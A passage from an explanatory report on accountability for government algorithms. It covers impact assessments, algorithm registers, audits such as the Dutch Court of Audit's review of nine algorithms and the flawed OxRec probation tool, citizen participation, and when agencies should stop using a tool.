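The government has to publish the results, but compliance looks poor. Das and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated tools in Canada in which only 4%, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. Some of the others may not have needed one, so the figure doesn't show how often agencies broke the rules. Still, a citizen who looks for an assessment of a particular tool usually won't find one.

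### Assessments in Europe and the United States

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and companies that provide public services such as transport or healthcare, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using certain high-risk systems. The assessment must describe which groups the system will affect, how it might harm them, how people will oversee it and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

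The organisation then reports to the national regulator, according to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026). The EU assessment produces no overall score, and the regulator doesn't have to approve it before the organisation can use the system. An agency therefore has more freedom than in Canada to describe a serious risk and use the system anyway. But it can't use points for one safeguard to offset a risk that the safeguard doesn't address.

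The rights assessment supplements the data protection impact assessment that many organisations already carry out. Ana's agency might store her data securely and have a legal basis for using it, yet check single mothers twice as often as other applicants. A data protection assessment could miss this if it focused on how the agency handles the data. The Dutch data protection authority has urged organisations to practise before the duty starts, and has set up a pilot where they can try the European template and get feedback.

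The Netherlands has its own human rights assessment for algorithms, but the interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) only recommends it. The ministry promised to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether it would make such assessments more binding.

In the United States, federal agencies list their AI uses in an inventory every year and mark those that are high-impact. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, agencies had a year to meet minimum requirements for these high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had to stop using any tool that did not meet the requirements by then, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

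The high-impact label is therefore very important, and the agency itself decides whether to apply it. If officials conclude that a risk score is not the "principal basis" for a decision, they avoid both the extra inventory entries and the minimum requirements. Even among deployed tools with the label, most had incomplete records in the 2025 inventory. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) finds that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

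### Has an assessment ever stopped a tool?

It is hard to find a government tool that an impact assessment clearly stopped. This may partly be because officials who drop a proposed tool after assessing it have nothing to register, so people outside the agency may never hear of it. Registers could fix this by including abandoned projects with a short explanation. The Eurocities standard already covers seven stages, from planned to retired.

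Amsterdam's experience suggests that paper reviews are also a weak test. Smart Check passed three of them, and only the live pilot showed that it performed poorly. No questionnaire could have shown this in advance. An assessment should therefore include predictions that the agency can check, such as "fewer than 50 of every 100 flags will be wrong", and set a date for checking them.

Few agencies seem ready to do this. Gemeente.nu reports that in a second study, the Dutch audit service examined algorithms at eight central government organisations. It found measurable indicators that matched the tool's purpose for only two. Only three organisations could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law. An impact assessment can't show whether a tool is worth its risks if the agency can't define what would count as success.

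### What would give them force?

Agencies publish more when they have to. British departments had published about six records before the year to May 2025, then published 53 during that year, roughly when publication became mandatory. Other pressures may have contributed, but departments probably didn't suddenly become so much keener on openness.

The Dutch register is still voluntary. The Dutch government promises on its *About the Algorithm Register* web page that a legal obligation "is coming", but in September 2025 Ministerie van BZK (2025) told parliament that it was too early for one. The ministry preferred to turn its Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules for government algorithms, into a standard that auditors could check. Agencies' leaders would then answer to elected councils for the audit results. This could work well, but a year later the audit service found that six of the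 eight organisations it studied had barely known the framework existed. Meanwhile, agencies can put other work first. Tuinman, the state secretary for defence, called the register valuable but gave operational effectiveness more weight.

Agencies should also publish a register entry before they use a tool. An entry that appears two years after launch may help a journalist, but it comes too late for people who want to object to the tool's adoption. The German proposal would include only systems that have been in use, partly because people learn little about what the government is doing now from a register full of plans. A clear status label and a filter would solve that problem. In Canada's register, 44% of the systems are still in development, and readers can easily tell them from the 39% in production.

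A duty to register or assess a tool also needs a penalty. A fine on a public body mostly moves public money around, so it may not worry the official who skipped the assessment. France's rule is stronger because it voids a fully automated decision if the notice about the algorithm is missing. A similar rule could cancel any refusal an agency reaches with an unregistered tool and require an official to decide again without it. The rule should cover only decisions against the person, because otherwise an agency's paperwork mistake could take away benefits thousands of people had already received. It should also cover tools that only select cases, or an agency could avoid the rule by saying the tool decided nothing.

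Finally, every decision letter should link to the register entry. Few claimants would think to look for the entry, but they read letters about their money. Participants in the 2021 discussions for CDEI, the British data-ethics body, wanted up-front notice with the details online. Ana's letter could include this: "We used a risk model to choose your application for checking. You can read how it works, how often it is wrong and how to challenge its use under entry 1234."

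The register entry would have to contain those things, which few entries now do, and cover the version of the tool that scored the claimant. Linking to the entry would also give the agency a reason to keep it accurate, because a claimant's lawyer could quote it in an appeal.

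## Who should check the tools on citizens' behalf?

Even if Ana's letter linked to a complete and accurate register entry, she would have trouble judging the model from it. She might read that 58 of every 100 flags are wrong, but she couldn't tell whether the agency had counted honestly or whether a better model was possible. Someone with more training and the right documents could. That is the argument for having expert intermediaries, such as audit offices, ombudsmen, regulators and campaign groups, examine tools for the public.

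De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) report in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* that researchers broadly agree transparency can help hold an organisation to account when there are "actors capable of processing the information". Some critics would therefore aim registers at oversight bodies and watchdogs instead of individual citizens. These intermediaries can also find mistakes that nobody has a reason to report, such as a defendant's risk score that is too low or a subsidy given to a business by mistake.

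But Ana still has to take somebody's word for it. If she distrusts the welfare ministry, she may see no reason to trust an audit office that the same state pays for. People rely on strangers to check lifts, medicines and restaurant kitchens, which is reasonable if they have evidence that the checks would catch a fault. With decision tools, it would help if the agency neither chose nor paid the checker, if the checker published its method so that a rival could repeat the work, and if bad results had consequences. The checker's record also matters, because a body that has passed every tool it examined would probably have passed Ana's whether or not it worked.

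Even a trustworthy auditor may not investigate the question Ana cares about. The auditor might confirm that only six employees can edit the model, when Ana wants to know why it keeps picking her. She would still need reasons for the decisions about her and a way to appeal them.

### How an audit runs

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the national government's spending and performance, audited nine government algorithms in 2022. Its full report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), describes the method in enough detail to follow each step. (Algemene Rekenkamer is the Court's Dutch name.)

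An auditor first decides which algorithms to examine. The Court looked for ones in current use that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be using badly. It also wanted a mix of fields and techniques, from simple decision trees to image recognition. Because it picked risky cases, its results don't show how government algorithms perform on average.

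The auditor then needs criteria. The Court had published a framework in 2021, based on existing laws and standards, with questions about management, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security. Ethical principles apply to all four areas. Auditors check, for example, whether the agency regularly weighs the tool's risks and whether the data contain unwanted bias. Few guidelines for such audits existed at the time, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in INTOSAI Journal, a publication for national audit offices.

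The Court asked each agency to explain how it limited every risk in the framework and to supply documents as proof. It also interviewed staff and inspected the models. The auditors could follow in outline how most of the models worked.

The auditors then tested each safeguard, rated it as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. If Ana's agency never compares its false positives across groups, for example, that safeguard is ineffective and the remaining risk is high by default. The auditors could lower the risk rating if the agency had some other protection, or if the tool only decided the order in which staff opened their post. At least two people made each assessment, and the agencies could respond with more evidence before it became final. A tool failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important point.

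Finally, an auditor publishes the findings and returns later to check whether the agency has acted on them. Without that follow-up, an agency can promise improvements and wait for people to forget.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

Three of the nine algorithms passed:

| What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sends traffic fines to the right person | Passed | |
| Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed | |
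| Matches records so that councils can check welfare payments | Passed | |
| Helps decide rent benefit | Failed | Weak control over staff access |
| Helps decide state pensions | Failed | Weak control over staff access |
| Scores requests for pandemic business support | Failed | Weak control over staff access |
| Predicts where crime will happen | Failed | No bias check or privacy assessment, and the police collected more data than they needed |
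| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | No proper agreements with the supplier |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | The agency couldn't verify how it worked |

Staff access to a benefits program matters to claimants. If dozens of employees can edit the program and nobody knows which ones, someone could change a rule by mistake and leave thousands of people with the wrong payment.

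The passport tool is an example of an agency making its own tool opaque. A supplier built and ran the software, and the contract had no clear terms covering it, so the agency couldn't check whether it rejected some groups' photos more often. The government later explained that the software only assesses the size and position of the head, and that an official makes the decision. This makes serious harm less likely, but the software relies partly on contrast between pixels, which could plausibly work less well for some skin tones. The agency could test this with a few hundred photos.

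A tool can meet the Court's basic requirements even if nobody knows how often it flags someone who has done nothing wrong. The third tool in the table, which passed, sends councils signals about welfare recipients, such as a possible second income. In Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a list of answers to questions from the Dutch lower house, the government said it had no figures on how often councils act on these signals or how often the signals are correct. The failures are also ambiguous. The Court found that most agencies hadn't checked for bias, but this doesn't show whether their tools were biased.

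The Dutch state secretary for digitisation responded by asking the ministries whether they could responsibly keep using the six algorithms that failed the audit while they were being repaired. The ministries' own information and privacy officers said yes, and she accepted their answer. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

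By October 2022 the justice minister was defending the police, pointing out that the auditors had rated 23 of their safeguards as fully effective and that most of the others existed but lacked proper records. The state secretary responsible for migration doubted that a simple search tool could be biased at all, though he promised an impact analysis. His doubt is hard to share, because a name search can easily confuse people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, like Mohamed Haddad in the Canadian border example.

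The police stopped using their crime-prediction tool in December 2025, more than three years after it failed the audit. The tool's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, attributes the decision to one of the police's own regular evaluations and doesn't mention the Court. The audit may have contributed, but the entry doesn't show whether it did.

The Court also has limited capacity. In February 2025 the interior ministry told parliament that the Court was examining three algorithms in its annual audit, as in previous years (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) had counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations, which would take 144 years to audit at that rate. The Court can sensibly skip the many that are experiments or no longer in use, but it relies on agencies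 to say which systems are risky. The same investigation found that agencies hadn't weighed the risks of more than half their systems and had an incentive to classify them as low risk.

### Audits that found wrong results

Other checkers have looked more closely at whether a tool gives the right answer. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate published its first investigation of algorithms, which covered the probation services. Probation officers used risk scores in about 44,000 cases a year to advise whether someone was likely to reoffend. Judges use this advice when sentencing people or considering early release.

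The worst problems were in the OxRec tool. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the formulas for suspects and for convicted people had been swapped since 2018. The tool also handled drug use incorrectly, left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. DutchNews.nl reports that the system was wrong 20% of the time, but the inspectorate's own announcement, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), says that risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of recommendations.

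Most of these errors made people look less dangerous than they were. Those people had no reason to complain, and anyone they later harmed couldn't have known about the score. Researchers had warned the ministry in 2020 that the tool's use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling, but the swapped formulas remained. Someone could probably have found them in an afternoon by calculating one suspect's score by hand and comparing it with the software's.

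The main probation service stopped using the algorithms. In answers to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer, the responsible state secretary said that the ministry had learned the nature and scale of the problems from the inspectorate's work. This is much clearer evidence that an audit had an effect than the crime-prediction case provides. The service is also investigating whether OxRec discriminates, because the tool's neighbourhood and income factors could do so indirectly.

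In Spain, the national police used a program called Veripol to identify false robbery reports. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish National Police Halts Veripol, Its Flagship AI To Detect False Reports* describes a University of Valencia report that found serious faults in it. The developers had assumed that 57% of the robbery reports they studied were false because so many cases were unsolved, but a real robbery can go unsolved if the thief gets away. They had also trained the program on just over 1,000 complaints, although Spain records about 60,000 violent robberies a year. A real victim could therefore have faced suspicion because of a pattern in a small and badly labelled sample.

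The police have stopped using Veripol, but it is harder to credit the university for this, because officers seem to have largely given up on the program before the institution did. The number of complaints they ran through it had already fallen from 49,702 in 2019 to 3,762 in 2022.

In response to the 2025 inspector general's report on racial disparities in American tax audits, the IRS agreed to the more modest step of monitoring those disparities every year.

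A local audit office can alert a city to possible problems in its tools, as Rotterdam's did in 2021. It warned that the city's welfare-fraud model might be using factors such as gender and neighbourhood, according to the trade magazine Compact. The city suspended the model that year, though it also had other reasons. When an opposition member of parliament asked about algorithms in local government, the interior minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because municipalities are responsible for their own algorithms. Residents of a town without an active audit office may therefore have nobody checking its algorithms for them. In a 2024 follow-up, Rotterdam's auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the city's algorithm register was meant to inform.

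### Choosing a checker

The main kinds of checker have different strengths:

| Checker | Access | Independence | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Complete | Low | Can stop the tool at once, if it wants to |
| A hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, since the agency pays and may hire it again | None |
| A state or city audit office | Usually a legal right to records | High | Can recommend changes and report to elected members |
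| A regulator | Legal powers within its field | High, if it has enough staff | Can usually order changes or impose fines |
| Journalists and researchers | Whatever they can obtain | High | None, apart from publicity |

Regulators enforce particular laws, so although they seem the best choice in principle, they may not catch a tool that complies with data protection law but is useless. They may also act late. The Dutch tax authority began using its childcare benefits model in 2013, and the data protection authority did not rule on the use of nationality until 2020.

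An agency's own evaluation can be valuable because the agency can act on the results itself. In 2023 the Dutch police withdrew a tool for predicting who would become violent because they doubted its usefulness, according to investigative journalists cited by NL Times (2023). But an agency that likes its tool can ask easy questions. A hired firm has a similar problem. Deloitte approved Amsterdam's welfare model before the pilot exposed its faults. Journalists have found biases that official checks missed, but their investigations depend on an agency's cooperation or on luck.

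A sensible division of work would therefore have agencies test every tool and save the data, an audit office repeat a random selection of those tests, and a regulator act on the failures. Agencies would then have to assume that any of their figures might be independently checked. This would also make better use of an audit office that can examine only three algorithms a year.

### What can participation add?

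Affected people and their advocates can notice problems that auditors don't think to look for. Whether their input improves a tool depends on who gets invited, when, and whether they can refuse.

De Troya and colleagues tried a form of participation based on the register entry for Avola, a program that applies welfare rules and advises caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality. Their eight participants were four municipal employees, two people from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. The researchers drew a map of the system, mainly from the register, showing who used the program, where its data came from and how someone could complain. Six of the participants then each attended one of two three-hour workshops to correct the map.

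The groups noticed different gaps. Municipal staff added the politicians who approve or reject a tool. Civil society staff added ways to complain outside the municipality and asked whether the published risk assessments applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added little and doubted that a map suited their work. One of them observed that the conversation between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it.

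The register recorded only that the municipality had completed a human rights assessment. When the researchers obtained the assessment, they found that officials, asked about error measurement, had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If nobody counts errors, 50 people with the same wrong result may look like 50 unrelated complaints. The researchers also worked out how an outdated address record could lead to a wrongful refusal if the caseworker trusted the program too much.

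These are possible failures, and the study found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. It also included no welfare recipients or caseworkers. De Troya and colleagues defend the choice of intermediaries, who have the legal or technical knowledge that people often need to get a remedy. An ombudsman's researcher also sees many cases, while a claimant knows mainly her own. But a claimant might have asked at once how to prove that she had moved twice, not three times, which she could not have learned from the register or the map. It would be better to invite both and pay claimants for their time.

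Avola was already in use when the workshops took place, so participants could improve only the description of the system. People have more influence before an agency signs a contract, when they can still question whether it should score claimants at all. Amsterdam consulted its recipients' council before the pilot, and the council got the model changed but could not stop the project.

A full veto would be hard to justify. Claimants have a special interest in how an agency checks claims, but taxpayers and future claimants have interests too. It would be better to let affected people, through the council, delay the tool until elected members have debated their objection and voted in public.

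### When should an agency have to stop?

An agency can keep using a tool that an audit office has failed. This was the default in the Netherlands in 2022, when all six algorithms that failed an audit stayed in use on assurances from officials in the ministries responsible for them. Under a refusal rule, an agency may not use a tool unless it meets set conditions, such as a legal basis, a measured error rate and a working appeal. The 2025 White House memorandum contained such a rule for high-impact AI, though agencies could grant themselves waivers.

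The strongest argument against refusing a tool is that the people who replace it may do worse, and nobody may be checking them. The Court of Audit notes that investigators found messages in which Dutch tax officials judged the risk of fraud by nationality and appearance. Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased. An auditor can at least inspect a program's written instructions. If a probation tool were wrong in 250 of every 1,000 cases and officers working alone were wrong in 350, switching it off would cause 100 more errors per 1,000 cases, and they would be harder to find.

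Stopping a tool also has practical drawbacks. When the Dutch benefits office shut down its risk model in 2020 for breaching data protection rules, it needed more staff to check applications. The Social Insurance Bank ran a promising pilot to detect misuse of personal care budgets, but the health minister halted it because a national version needed a new law. By early 2022 the government still hadn't decided whether to propose one, and the offices that grant the budgets lacked warnings they could have used.

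These are good reasons to compare a tool with its replacement before banning it, but they don't justify every tool that outperforms an official. The refusal in the care-budget case was right, because an accurate tool doesn't give an agency legal authority it lacks. A tool known to give wrong answers about people's freedom should also be suspended until someone repairs it. If only paperwork is missing, a deadline for producing it would usually be enough. The rule should be strictest before launch, when the old process still has its staff and refusing the tool takes nothing away from anyone.

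Where a tool only chooses whom to check, an agency can also replace it with random selection, which doesn't depend on officials' hunches. At Ana's agency, random checks would find far fewer errors and bother more honest applicants. But they would be spread evenly, and they would give the agency the data it needs to find out whether it should bring the tool back.
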